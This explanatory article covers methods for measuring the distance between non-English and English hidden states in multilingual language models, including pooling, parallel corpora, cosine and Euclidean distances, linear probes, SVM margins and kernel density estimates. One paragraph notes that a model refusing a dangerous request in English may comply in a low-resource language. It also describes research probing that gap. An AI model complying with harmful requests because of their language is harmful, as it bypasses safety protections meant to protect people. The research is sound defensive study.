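# Measuring how far other languages lie from English inside language models

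## Hidden states, parallel text and the choice of an English reference

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two sentences that mean the same thing in English and Swahili yield different vectors. Researchers measure the distance between such vectors for each language, hoping to learn how well a model handles languages other than English.

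"Distance from English" can refer to several quantities, and each depends on the model layer, the text, and the method of condensing a sentence into one vector.

### From a sentence to one vector

The model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector that a model holds for a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, write the step from one layer to the next as

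$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Because every layer adds to the previous hidden state, the hidden state keeps the same length throughout. It has 768 entries in each of the twelve layers of XLM-R, the multilingual model that *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) uses as its case study.

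A researcher can therefore compute a distance from English after any layer, and the result will differ between layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes languages as occupying separate spaces in the first and last few layers, and the model as processing meaning mostly in between. Studies also choose layers by different rules. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, 2026) reports results for the fourth, eighth and twelfth layers of XLM-R. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) uses whichever layer gives the best match with English. Under that second rule, a language that comes close to English in only one layer can score as well as a language that stays close through many.

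A sentence of twenty tokens produces twenty hidden states per layer, and its translation may produce fifty, so the two do not line up token by token. Most studies condense each sentence into a single vector, a step known as pooling. Li and colleagues keep only the last token's hidden state. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole sentence. The other common choice is a plain average over tokens, but this gives the early tokens the same weight as the later ones, even though their states reflect less context. A position-weighted average corrects for this by weighting each token in proportion to its position. In a four-token sentence, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

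Two further methods put extra text around the sentence. One wraps it in an English instruction to give its meaning in one word and takes the hidden state at the end. Al Ali and colleagues point out that the English instruction builds some of the relation to English into the vector. Their alternative uses no instruction. It shows the model a few descriptions in the sentence's language, each followed by the name of the thing described, then supplies the sentence as the final description and takes the hidden state just before the model would produce a name. They compared all five methods on 44 languages and three model families. No method was best in every setting, but the position-weighted average was the best predictor of a model's performance in a language in more settings than any other method.

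Pooling is optional. Meyer and Buys (2026) compare individual tokens in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*. *ShifCon* (2024), which presents a method for improving a model's weaker languages, averages over all the tokens of a thousand sentences per language.

### Holding the meaning fixed

If the English sample consists of news and the Swahili sample of recipes, the gap between their hidden states reflects subject matter as well as language. Parallel text, the same sentences in several languages, removes most of the effect of subject matter. The usual source is FLORES, which began as a test of translation to and from Nepali and Sinhala. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) extended it to 101 languages with 3,001 sentences of about 20 words each, drawn from news, children's and travel articles on three Wikimedia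 sites. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) expanded it to 204 languages, using professional translators and separate reviewers. Volunteers and researchers have since added more languages under the name FLORES+.

Chang and colleagues used ordinary web text instead of parallel text, with about 262,000 tokens per language. This sample is far larger than FLORES can provide, but its topics may differ between languages.

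FLORES sentences match in meaning only as far as their translations are accurate. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of 50 sentences in each of four languages by one native speaker per language. The checkers found 34 fully correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Many of the faults were slight, such as spacing errors in South Azerbaijani, but 13 of the Jinghpaw sentences had lost the meaning of the original. The sample is small, with only one checker per language. Still, if a translation means something different from the English, its hidden state should differ too, even in a model that handles Jinghpaw perfectly, and the distance between them would be due to the dataset.

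The source sentences also come from English-language sites. Jinghpaw, for example, has no settled word for the "net point" of tennis and no native word for spring, since its speakers live in a climate without four seasons. A translator has to paraphrase these terms, and the paraphrasing may account for some of the distance from English.

### Three distances under one name

Two formulas do most of the work. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

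$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

and the cosine distance depends only on the angle between them,

$$1 - \cos(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of one vector changes the Euclidean distance but not the cosine distance.

A model represents sentence $x$ in language $L$ at a given layer as a vector $h_L(x)$, and the average of these vectors over many sentences is the language mean, $\mu_L$. Distance from English can mean $\|\mu_L - \mu_{en}\|$, the length of the language offset, which is the vector from the English mean to the mean of the other language. It can also mean the distance between a sentence and its English translation, $\|h_L(x) - h_{en}(x)\|$ or its cosine counterpart, averaged over all sentence pairs. Researchers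 studying cross-lingual alignment, the property that texts with the same meaning get similar vectors, generally use the second measure.

The remaining quantity compares a single sentence with English as a whole, without using a translation. The crudest version is the distance from $h_L(x)$ to the English mean. More careful versions use a classifier trained to separate English hidden states from those of other languages, or an estimate of how densely English hidden states fill each part of the space. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) takes this approach to identify which language's region a hidden state most resembles.

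Two languages can be equally far from English by one measure but not by another, as a toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows. Let the English vectors for two sentences be (5, 1) and (5, 3). Language A has (2, 1) and (2, 3) for the same sentences, and language B has the same two vectors in the opposite order. Both languages have the mean (2, 2), which lies 3 units from the English mean of (5, 2). Each of the four non-English vectors lies about 3.2 units from the English mean. A and B are therefore equally far from English by either of these measures. They differ only when each sentence is compared with its own English translation, which gives a distance of 3 units for A and about 3.6 for B.

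For parallel text an exact identity connects the language means to the sentence pairs. If $\Delta(x) = h_L(x) - h_{en}(x)$, then

$$\text{average of } \|\Delta(x)\|^2 = \|\mu_L-\mu_{en}\|^2 + \text{average of } \|\Delta(x) - (\mu_L-\mu_{en})\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the offset that all sentences of the language share. The second is the mismatch that remains sentence by sentence. The sum is 9 + 0 for language A and 9 + 4 for language B.

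Subtracting the language mean, $h_L(x) - \mu_L$, removes the shared term. Doing this for every language, including English, sets every language mean to zero, so the distance between the means is zero for any model. In the toy case, A's vectors now coincide with the English ones, while each of B's vectors points in the opposite direction from its English counterpart. Before the subtraction, the average cosine similarities differed only slightly, at 0.93 for A and 0.85 for B; after it, they are 1 and −1. A related operation also adds the English mean, $h_L(x) - \mu_L + \mu_{en}$, which shifts all of a language's vectors so that their mean matches the English mean.

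High raw cosines are common in real models too. Veitsman and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.98 between Spanish sentences and their English translations in XLM-R before they tried to bring the languages closer together. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated sentences, so some studies instead count how often a sentence's nearest neighbour is its own translation.

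Li and colleagues take 100 mathematics problems, subtract the hidden state for the other language from the hidden state for English on each problem, and average the differences. An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so the result is the language offset with its sign reversed. They take the hidden states from the end of answers that the model wrote in each language. The problems are parallel, but the answers may not be, so the vector reflects any errors in the Swahili answers as well as the difference in language.

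### Resource tiers and what stands behind them

Studies of distance usually sort languages from high-resource to low-resource by how much training text exists for them. Ideally, researchers would count the text used to train the model under study, but developers seldom publish it, as Meyer and Buys note about the nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models they examined. Researchers therefore count text from other sources.

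The most common stand-in is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has supplied much of the training text for many language models, usually after others have filtered it. Common Crawl runs language detection on its HTML pages and counts each page under its main language. The detector covers 160 languages, so pages in any other language are not counted under that language. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) classes languages as low-resource if their share of the archive is below 0.1%. Tamil falls below that threshold and Italian above it, although Tamil has more speakers.

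Other studies use cleaned collections. *MADLAD-400* (2023) gathered every Common Crawl snapshot available in August 2022 and sorted the text into 419 languages. Meyer and Buys use it to group languages into five tiers, and *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a set of training instructions for European languages, uses it to group them into three. *BYOL* (2026), a scheme for adding languages to existing models, uses the newer FineWeb2 collection because an older, widely cited ranking of languages predates today's models.

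| Study | What it counts | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Buys | Characters in MADLAD-400 | Under 100 million | Over 200 billion |
| *EuroAlpaca* | Tokens in MADLAD-400 | Under 100 million | 5 billion or more |
| *BYOL* | Words in FineWeb2 | Up to 5 million | Over 100 billion |

The cut-offs and the units both differ, and a Chinese character carries more information than an English one. The two collections are also not independent evidence, because both derive from Common Crawl. In *M-GATE*, a test of language proficiency, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) combine a language's share of Common Crawl with two ratings of its digital and institutional support. They then use judgement, placing Korean and Arabic in their top tier, above Czech, because the leading laboratories invest in those languages.

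The same language can therefore get different labels in different studies. Li and colleagues call Thai and Swahili low-resource, but Burkert and colleagues put Thai, with 0.37% of Common Crawl, in their middle tier, and Meyer and Buys put Swahili in their own middle tier. A claim that low-resource languages lie far from English should come with a list of the languages included.

### Why English, and why anyone wants the number

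Burkert and colleagues report that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, against 0.0001% for Fijian. The English share can be even higher in a model's pretraining data. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, it was 89.7%. Al Ali and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 translate words between two non-English languages and decoded its hidden states partway through the model. The result was often the English word. If English serves as an intermediate step for other languages, it is a natural reference for measuring how far away they lie.

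The choice of English as the reference may matter less than it seems. For Qwen3-14B, Al Ali and colleagues found that a language's cosine similarity to English correlated at 0.98 with its average similarity to the other languages when they pooled hidden states with a plain average, but at only 0.60 with a position-weighted average. The role of English also varies between models. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* found that when the hidden states of the highly multilingual Apertus-8B resembled a language other than the task's, that language was almost never English.

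Researchers are interested in measuring distance from English largely because models perform unevenly across languages. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29, and the scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The gap between low-resource languages and others has been narrowing with successive model releases. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 81.2% of a set of translated mathematics problems in Spanish and 12.4% in Swahili. If distance from English predicted such gaps, researchers could estimate them from some translated sentences, whereas a proper test needs questions and answers in every language.

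Safety may be uneven in the same way, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English can still comply in another language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looks for the cause in the hidden states. It trains a classifier to tell safe from unsafe requests in English, applies it unchanged to other languages, and examines whether harmful requests in those languages are closer to the unsafe or the safe English ones.

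Researchers disagree about what the distance means. Li and colleagues treat it as a sign of weaker processing, in which hidden states that don't reach the English region miss the better reasoning available there. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest instead that most of the distance is a harmless marker of the text's language and can be removed by subtracting the language mean. The work of Meyer and Buys raises the possibility that the distance is a by-product of how tightly a language's hidden states cluster, which varies with its script and the amount of training text.

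## Linear probes and support vector machine margins

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states to test whether those states encode a property, such as the language of the text. The language model stays fixed. If a probe can separate English hidden states from Swahili ones, the two sets lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and a sentence's position relative to that boundary is one measure of its distance from English.

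### Training a probe

The researcher picks a layer, runs a few thousand English and Swahili sentences through the model, and pools each sentence into one vector $h$. English vectors get the label 1 and Swahili vectors the label 0. A logistic probe has one weight for each dimension, collected in a vector $w$, plus a single number $b$, and it converts a hidden state into a probability:

$$p(\text{English} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

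The probability is above one half when the score $w\cdot h+b$ is positive and below one half when it is negative. The points with a score of zero form a plane that divides the space in two.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ in small steps to reduce a loss, which is $-\log p$ for each English sentence and $-\log(1-p)$ for each Swahili one. An English sentence with $p = 0.9$ adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with $p = 0.1$ adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The researcher then counts how many sentences not used in training fall on the correct side of the plane.

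With more than two languages, the probe has a separate $w$ and $b$ for each language and predicts the language with the highest score. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies this form of probe to the first, middle and last layers of Qwen-2.5 and of LaBSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors. It also labels each sentence by the languages of its nearest neighbours, a test that does not assume a flat boundary.

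The weight vector $w$ need not point in the same direction as the language offset. If Swahili differs from English by 3 units in one dimension, where sentences vary widely, and by 1 unit in another, where they hardly vary, the second dimension separates the languages better. The probe therefore relies mostly on the second dimension, although most of the offset lies in the first.

### Why accuracy is not distance

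If the hidden states of two languages lie along a single line and each forms a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the best boundary is halfway between the two means. Its accuracy depends only on the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation. A ratio of 2 gives 84%, and a ratio of 4.65 gives 99%. A gap of 0.0465 with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore gives the same accuracy as a gap of 46.5 with a standard deviation of 10. At a ratio of 10, the classifier makes about one error in 3.5 million, so further separation has almost no effect on accuracy.

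High dimensions make the mismatch worse, because many tiny differences add up. The hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions. Suppose that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that Swahili differs from English by 0.0777 in every one. The two means are then about 4.65 units apart, which is enough for an ideally placed plane to classify 99% of sentences correctly. Two randomly chosen English sentences are about 85 units apart. Real dimensions are not independent, but the example shows that a plane can separate two languages almost perfectly even when the offset between them is much smaller than the usual distance between two English sentences.

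A small change to a prompt can make hidden states linearly separable. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with and without one extra sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. A plane could separate the hidden states of the two versions more often than it could separate those of abstracts from different scientific fields.

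Accuracy can also stop rising while the hidden states keep changing. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that language probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceed 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, but the similarity between the vectors representing different languages kept falling and was lowest in layers 22 to 32. The probe's loss also reached its minimum in the deeper layers. Loss is therefore more informative than accuracy when accuracy is near 100%, though neither is a distance.

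Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) state in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* that classification accuracy does not measure how far apart two clusters are. Their classifier distinguished ordinary language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They therefore measured separation with another score, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them.

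### The support vector machine

If some plane separates the training sentences perfectly, many others do too, and training a logistic probe doesn't use a geometric rule to choose among them. Doubling $w$ and $b$ leaves the plane where it was but pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1, which lowers the loss. The length of $w$ therefore depends on when training stops or on an added penalty for long weight vectors, so a raw score of 8, for example, can't be read as a distance.

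Dividing by the length of $w$ fixes the units. Moving one unit away from the plane at a right angle changes the score by $\|w\|$, so the signed distance of a hidden state $x$ from the plane is

$$\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|}$$

It is positive on the English side and negative on the other. Doubling $w$ and $b$ now changes nothing.

A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the plane that leaves the widest empty gap between the two classes. English sentences get the label $y=1$ and the others $y=-1$. The weights are scaled so that the closest sentences on each side have scores of 1 and −1. Each of those sentences lies $1/\|w\|$ from the plane, so the gap, or margin, is $2/\|w\|$ wide. As *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, maximizing the margin is the same as minimizing $\|w\|^2$.

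In the toy example from the previous section, the English vectors were (5, 1) and (5, 3), and those of language A were (2, 1) and (2, 3). The SVM has $w=(2/3,0)$ and $b=-7/3$. Every English sentence scores 1, every sentence in A scores −1, and the gap is $2/(2/3)=3$. Language B, which had A's two vectors in the opposite order, gives the same result. An SVM uses no information about which sentence translates which, so it cannot detect the mismatch that distinguished B from A.

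The gap depends only on the sentences closest to the boundary. Suppose language A also has a third sentence at (4.5, 2), perhaps because it consists mostly of English names. The distance between the language means falls from 3 to about 2.2, but the gap falls from 3 to 0.5. The textbook appendix *Support Vector Machines* warns that a single outlier can shift such a boundary drastically or make a clean separation impossible.

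The usual remedy is a soft margin, which lets some sentences fall inside the gap or on the wrong side at a price. As Saglam and colleagues write it, the task is to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which sentence $i$ violates the margin, and $C$ sets how heavily violations are penalized. With the five toy sentences, $C=1$ gives a gap of 3 and leaves the outlier on the English side. $C=4$ gives a gap of 1, and any $C$ of 8 or more gives the hard-margin gap of 0.5. The same hidden states give three different distances, so a reported margin means little without the value of $C$.

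Some researchers also plot signed distance against the density of hidden states, and others measure it from a boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

### Small samples in many dimensions

With 100 sentences in each of two languages and 3,584 dimensions, finding a plane that separates the training data does not show that the model represents the languages differently. Requiring a score of 1 on every English sentence and −1 on every Swahili sentence gives 200 equations in 3,585 unknowns, which are the weights and $b$. If the vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for any assignment of labels, so a probe could also perfectly separate 200 English sentences divided at random into two groups.

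More data helps only slowly. For points with no special alignment, random labels are separable half the time when there are twice as many points as unknowns, which here means 7,170 points. All 3,001 FLORES-101 sentences in English and one other language make only 6,002 points, so almost any random labelling of them is separable. Saglam and colleagues had a related problem and dropped economics and quantitative finance from their study because each field had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, fewer than the number of dimensions in some models.

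Margins on training data are just as misleading. In the idealised model above, with 3,584 independent dimensions, two random groups of 100 English sentences have a gap of about 8 units. Two languages whose true means are 4.65 units apart would have a gap of less than 10, most of it due to chance. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, which should reduce the effect. A researcher can measure the effect by shuffling the labels and refitting the SVM.

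Testing on held-out sentences solves the main problem, overfitting, because a plane that fits random labels does no better than guessing on new data. Kisako and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of their texts and testing on the remaining fifth in each round. They needed held-out tests because they had only about a thousand texts, fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations of one of their models, a version of Gemma 2 9B.

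Held-out accuracy still depends on the amount of training data. In the same idealised model, a plane fitted to 100 sentences per language would score only about 87% on new sentences, against 99% for the best possible plane. A weak result may therefore mean that the sample was too small, not that the languages overlap. The choice of regularisation, which $C$ controls in an SVM, is crucial when dimensions far outnumber samples, according to the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

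The width of the model also affects how easily a plane can separate two groups. Saglam and colleagues tested whether a plane could perfectly separate each of 15 pairs of scientific fields, with at least 14,560 abstracts per field. In its best layer, the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, separated none of the pairs, although its average accuracy was 96.7%. GPT-2 XL, with 1,600 dimensions, separated 8, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096, separated all 15. Larger models probably represent the fields better, but extra dimensions also make separation easier whatever the vectors represent.

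### Comparing languages, layers and models

An SVM trained on English and Hindi produces a different plane from one trained on English and Swahili. Suppose the English mean is at (0, 0), the Hindi mean at (4, 0) and the Swahili mean at (0, 4). The Hindi plane runs halfway between the English and Hindi means, and the Swahili mean lies 2 units from it on the English side, the same distance as the English mean. Signed distances of −2 from the Hindi plane and −2 from the Swahili plane are measured along different directions and from different zero points, so the equal values do not show that the two languages are equally far from English.

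One solution is to train a single plane to separate English from all the other languages. Every language then has a position on the same scale, but the scale captures only the part of each language's offset from English that is perpendicular to the plane.

Another approach is to keep a separate direction for each language pair and report the gap in units of spread. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, took 20,000 sentence pairs per language pair and found the 150 directions along which the hidden states varied most. He then selected the one with the largest Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Unlike accuracy, Cohen's *d* keeps increasing as two languages move apart, and it doesn't change if all the vectors double in length.

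That last property matters when researchers compare layers. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, and the vectors usually grow longer from layer to layer. If the vectors in layer 20 were twice as long as those in layer 10 but otherwise identical, every distance and margin would double, even though the relation between the languages had not changed.

Vector length can also differ between languages within a layer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.786 between a language's average vector length at layer 32 and its share of training resources, and divides each language's distance by its average vector length. Because better-resourced languages tend to have longer vectors, this shrinks their distances relative to those of low-resource languages. Dividing all distances by one common length would preserve the ranking, so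 the choice of normalisation can change which language appears farther away.

Comparisons between models are more difficult because models can give identical probabilities for every next token but have different internal vectors. A model computes these probabilities from the dot products of its final hidden state with one output vector per token. If an invertible matrix $M$ transforms the hidden states and its inverse transpose $M^{-\top}$ transforms the output vectors, every dot product stays the same. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, linear probing works in all models with identical next-token probabilities or in none of them.

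The same transformation can change distances. The transformed probe, with weights $M^{-\top}w$, gives every sentence the same score as before, but the length of its weight vector can change, and the margin changes with it. Stretching the first axis of the Hindi and Swahili example tenfold would move Hindi from 4 to 40 units away from English and leave Swahili at 4, without changing anything the model writes. Marconato and colleagues suggest that training could favour some of the equivalent versions over others, so distances may vary less than this in real models. Even so, a margin in one model's final layer is not directly comparable with a margin in another's.

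### Five languages in six models

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to identify language at all 268 layers of six models. They used 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences for each of English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. They took the last token's hidden state and rescaled every vector to remove differences in length between layers. They also trained a small neural network on the same vectors. It can draw curved boundaries, so it should do better than the probes if flat boundaries are inadequate.

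Before the first layer, accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing among five languages. After the first layer, it averaged between 93% and 100%, depending on the model. Kim and Lee interpret the jump as an early reorganisation of language information. A simpler explanation is that the last token's vector initially represents only that token, which may be a punctuation mark, and the first layer's attention adds information from the rest of the sentence.

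| Model | First layer | Last layer | Chinese only, last layer | Gain from curved boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.0% | 96.6% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 99.7% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 0.0 |
| OpenR1-7B | 92.8% | 97.2% | 88.7% | −0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 88.4% | 59.2% | +4.5 |

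The paper reports accuracy above 90% in every layer after the embeddings for all six models, and an average advantage of less than one point for curved boundaries over straight ones. Its detailed results support this for most of the models but not for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, whose last-layer accuracy was 88.4%. For that model, curved boundaries gained 4.5 points on average across the layers, and 8.5 points for Chinese. The average advantage over all six models is below one point only because the other five show almost none.

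The Chinese results are another reason not to treat accuracy as distance. Chinese is the only one of the five languages not written in the Latin alphabet, yet it had the lowest last-layer accuracy in four of the six models.

Kim and Lee then assigned each token in a model's vocabulary to the language whose probe weight vector was most similar to the token's output vector. At the layer where the most tokens were assigned to Chinese, 16.4% of those tokens were actually Chinese in models trained on substantial Chinese text, compared with 3.9% in models trained mainly on English. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to the training data's effect on the model's geometry. But a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens would produce a higher percentage even if the weight vectors had nothing to do with Chinese. The figures for Spanish, French and German, all 2% or less, are hard to interpret because they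 identified these languages by their accented letters, which many words in these languages lack.

### Parallel sentences and 200 languages

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) tested the view that the middle layers of a model are largely independent of language. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions, and 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They averaged the vectors over each sentence's tokens, standardised them within each layer, and computed the mean for each language. They then used cosine distance to find which language mean was closest to each sentence. If a layer encoded only meaning, a sentence would be equally close to all three means.

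In layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 100% of sentences were closest to their own language's mean. The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. Repeating the test on TED talk transcripts gave a minimum of 92%, for French in layer 3. With 400,000 sentences and only 2,048 dimensions, the languages are very unlikely to separate this well by chance.

In layer 8 of the same experiment, Portuguese sentences were 0.16 standard deviations farther than average from the Spanish mean and 0.81 farther than average from the French mean. Almost none of them were closest to either mean, so counting correct assignments would make Spanish and French look equally separable from Portuguese. The distances also reflect how closely Spanish and Portuguese are related.

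Martins and Dunn also trained a logistic probe on about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language and a fifth of the data held out. They report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of a language's sentences that the probe identifies with the share of its predictions for that language that are correct. The average over all languages was 0.91 in layer 1, 0.90 in layers 2 to 4 and 0.89 in layer 5. From layer 6 to layer 16 it stayed between 0.88 and 0.89.

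| Layer | All languages | English | Spanish | Galician | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The middle layers therefore carry nearly as much readable information about language as the first and last ones, at least in this small model. Each language's score depends heavily on which other languages are in the set. The probe almost never misses Thai, the only language in the set written in Thai script, but it confuses Hindi with several others that share its script. Removing those languages would raise Hindi's score without changing its hidden states.

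Martins and Dunn take their clusters as initial evidence that the model uses language information in its middle layers. A probe cannot establish that, because information can be readable without affecting the output. Srivastav tested for an effect by altering the hidden states of Qwen 3.5-2B along the direction that best separated English from Chinese. For English prompts, pushing hidden states toward Chinese at layer 18 of 24 made 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 3% for an equally large push in a random direction. For Chinese prompts, 89% of the output characters were Chinese without intervention. Removing the same direction in an early or middle layer left that share unchanged, possibly because later layers recovered the language from other directions or other tokens. Removing it in the last layer cut the share to 18%. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* points out that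 a hidden state can also lie closest to one language's region without decoding into words of that language.

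## Density estimates and distances between distributions

Density methods estimate where English hidden states are common and where they are rare, then measure where the hidden states of other languages fall. They use the whole sample, while a support vector machine's margin depends on the few sentences nearest the separating plane. They also account for how widely the sentences scatter, which the distance between two language means ignores.

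A new toy example shows why scatter matters. Four English sentences have the hidden states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so the English mean is (0, 0). Language A has two sentences at (3.5, 0) and (4.5, 0), and language B has two at (0, 1.75) and (0, 2.25). A's mean lies 4 units from the English mean and B's lies 2. The maximum-margin gap is 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B, so A is farther from English by both measures. Yet English sentences reach 2 units from their mean in A's direction and only half a unit in B's, so B's position is more unusual relative to the scatter of English sentences.

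### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate turns a list of numbers into a smooth curve that is high where the numbers crowd together. It puts a small bump on each number and averages the bumps. For values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the curve is

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and $h$ is its width, known as the bandwidth. The area under the curve is always 1, so a narrow curve has to be tall.

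The choice of bandwidth can determine whether the same data look like two separate languages or two overlapping ones. In the toy example, the first coordinates are −2, 0, 0 and 2 for English and 3.5 and 4.5 for A. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the English curve has three separate peaks, and A's curve is practically zero at 2, the nearest English value. With a bandwidth of 1.5, the English curve has one broad hump, and at 2 A's curve is almost as high as the English one (0.11 against 0.12).

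Plotting software usually picks the bandwidth by a formula, commonly $1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the sample. For 100 sentences this gives 0.42 standard deviations, which makes the curve about 9% wider than the data. A language whose sentences are more scattered gets a wider bandwidth. If the sentences form two separate clusters, the gap between the clusters increases $s$, and the curve may show them as one.

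The method works in any number of dimensions in principle, but the data it needs grows very quickly as dimensions are added. In the previous section's idealised model, with 3,584 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random English sentences are about 85 units apart. At that distance, the height of a bump of width 1 has fallen by a factor of more than $10^{1500}$, so the estimated density at a new English sentence is practically zero, as it is for a Swahili sentence or random noise. Much wider bumps would reach the new sentence but blur the difference between the languages. Researchers therefore project the hidden states onto a single direction and smooth the resulting numbers.

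### A density plot of signed distances

Li and colleagues use this combination to show the effect of adding vectors to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have 3,584 dimensions, as the model runs. Their plot has four panels: before the first vector is added, after it is added, after some further layers, and after a second vector restores the original language. The vertical axis is estimated density, and the horizontal axis is the "SVM-derived signed distance to the mean English representation".

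An SVM gives a distance to a plane, not to a mean. The most natural reading is that Li and colleagues took the direction perpendicular to the plane and measured positions along it from the English mean:

$$s(h) = \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu_{en})}{\|w\|}$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so only the plane's tilt matters, not its location. On another reading, zero marks the plane. In the toy example, with a plane between English and A, this would put the English mean at 2.75 and A's mean at −1.25.

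Li and colleagues do not say which calculation they used. They also do not state, in the main text or the appendices, which classes the SVM separated, which layer the hidden states came from, which sentences they used to train the SVM, or what bandwidth they chose.

If each language has its own fitted plane, the curves are not comparable, just as the Hindi and Swahili distances in the previous section are not. A shared plane can still hide differences between languages. In the toy example, the maximum-margin plane separating English from languages A and B runs diagonally. Along the direction perpendicular to that plane, the means of A and B are both 1.79 units from the English mean, so the two languages would appear equally far from English.

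Comparing the panels also requires a fixed axis. If Li and colleagues refitted the SVM for each panel, the axis may have changed. If they kept one axis, adding a fixed vector moves every sentence of a language by nearly the same amount along it. The amounts differ slightly because they then rescale each hidden state to its original length. The shift toward English between the first two panels would then result mostly from the addition itself. The close overlap in the third panel would be more informative, since several of the model's own layers act between the addition and that panel.

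The shape of the curves depends on which sentences are plotted. When an SVM has only a few hundred training sentences in 3,584 dimensions, most of them can end up exactly on the edge of the margin. Plotting them would then produce a narrow spike for each class, however widely the hidden states scatter. Plotting held-out sentences avoids this. The width of a curve also depends on the bandwidth, which is a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' remark that English and Chinese cluster more densely than the other languages.

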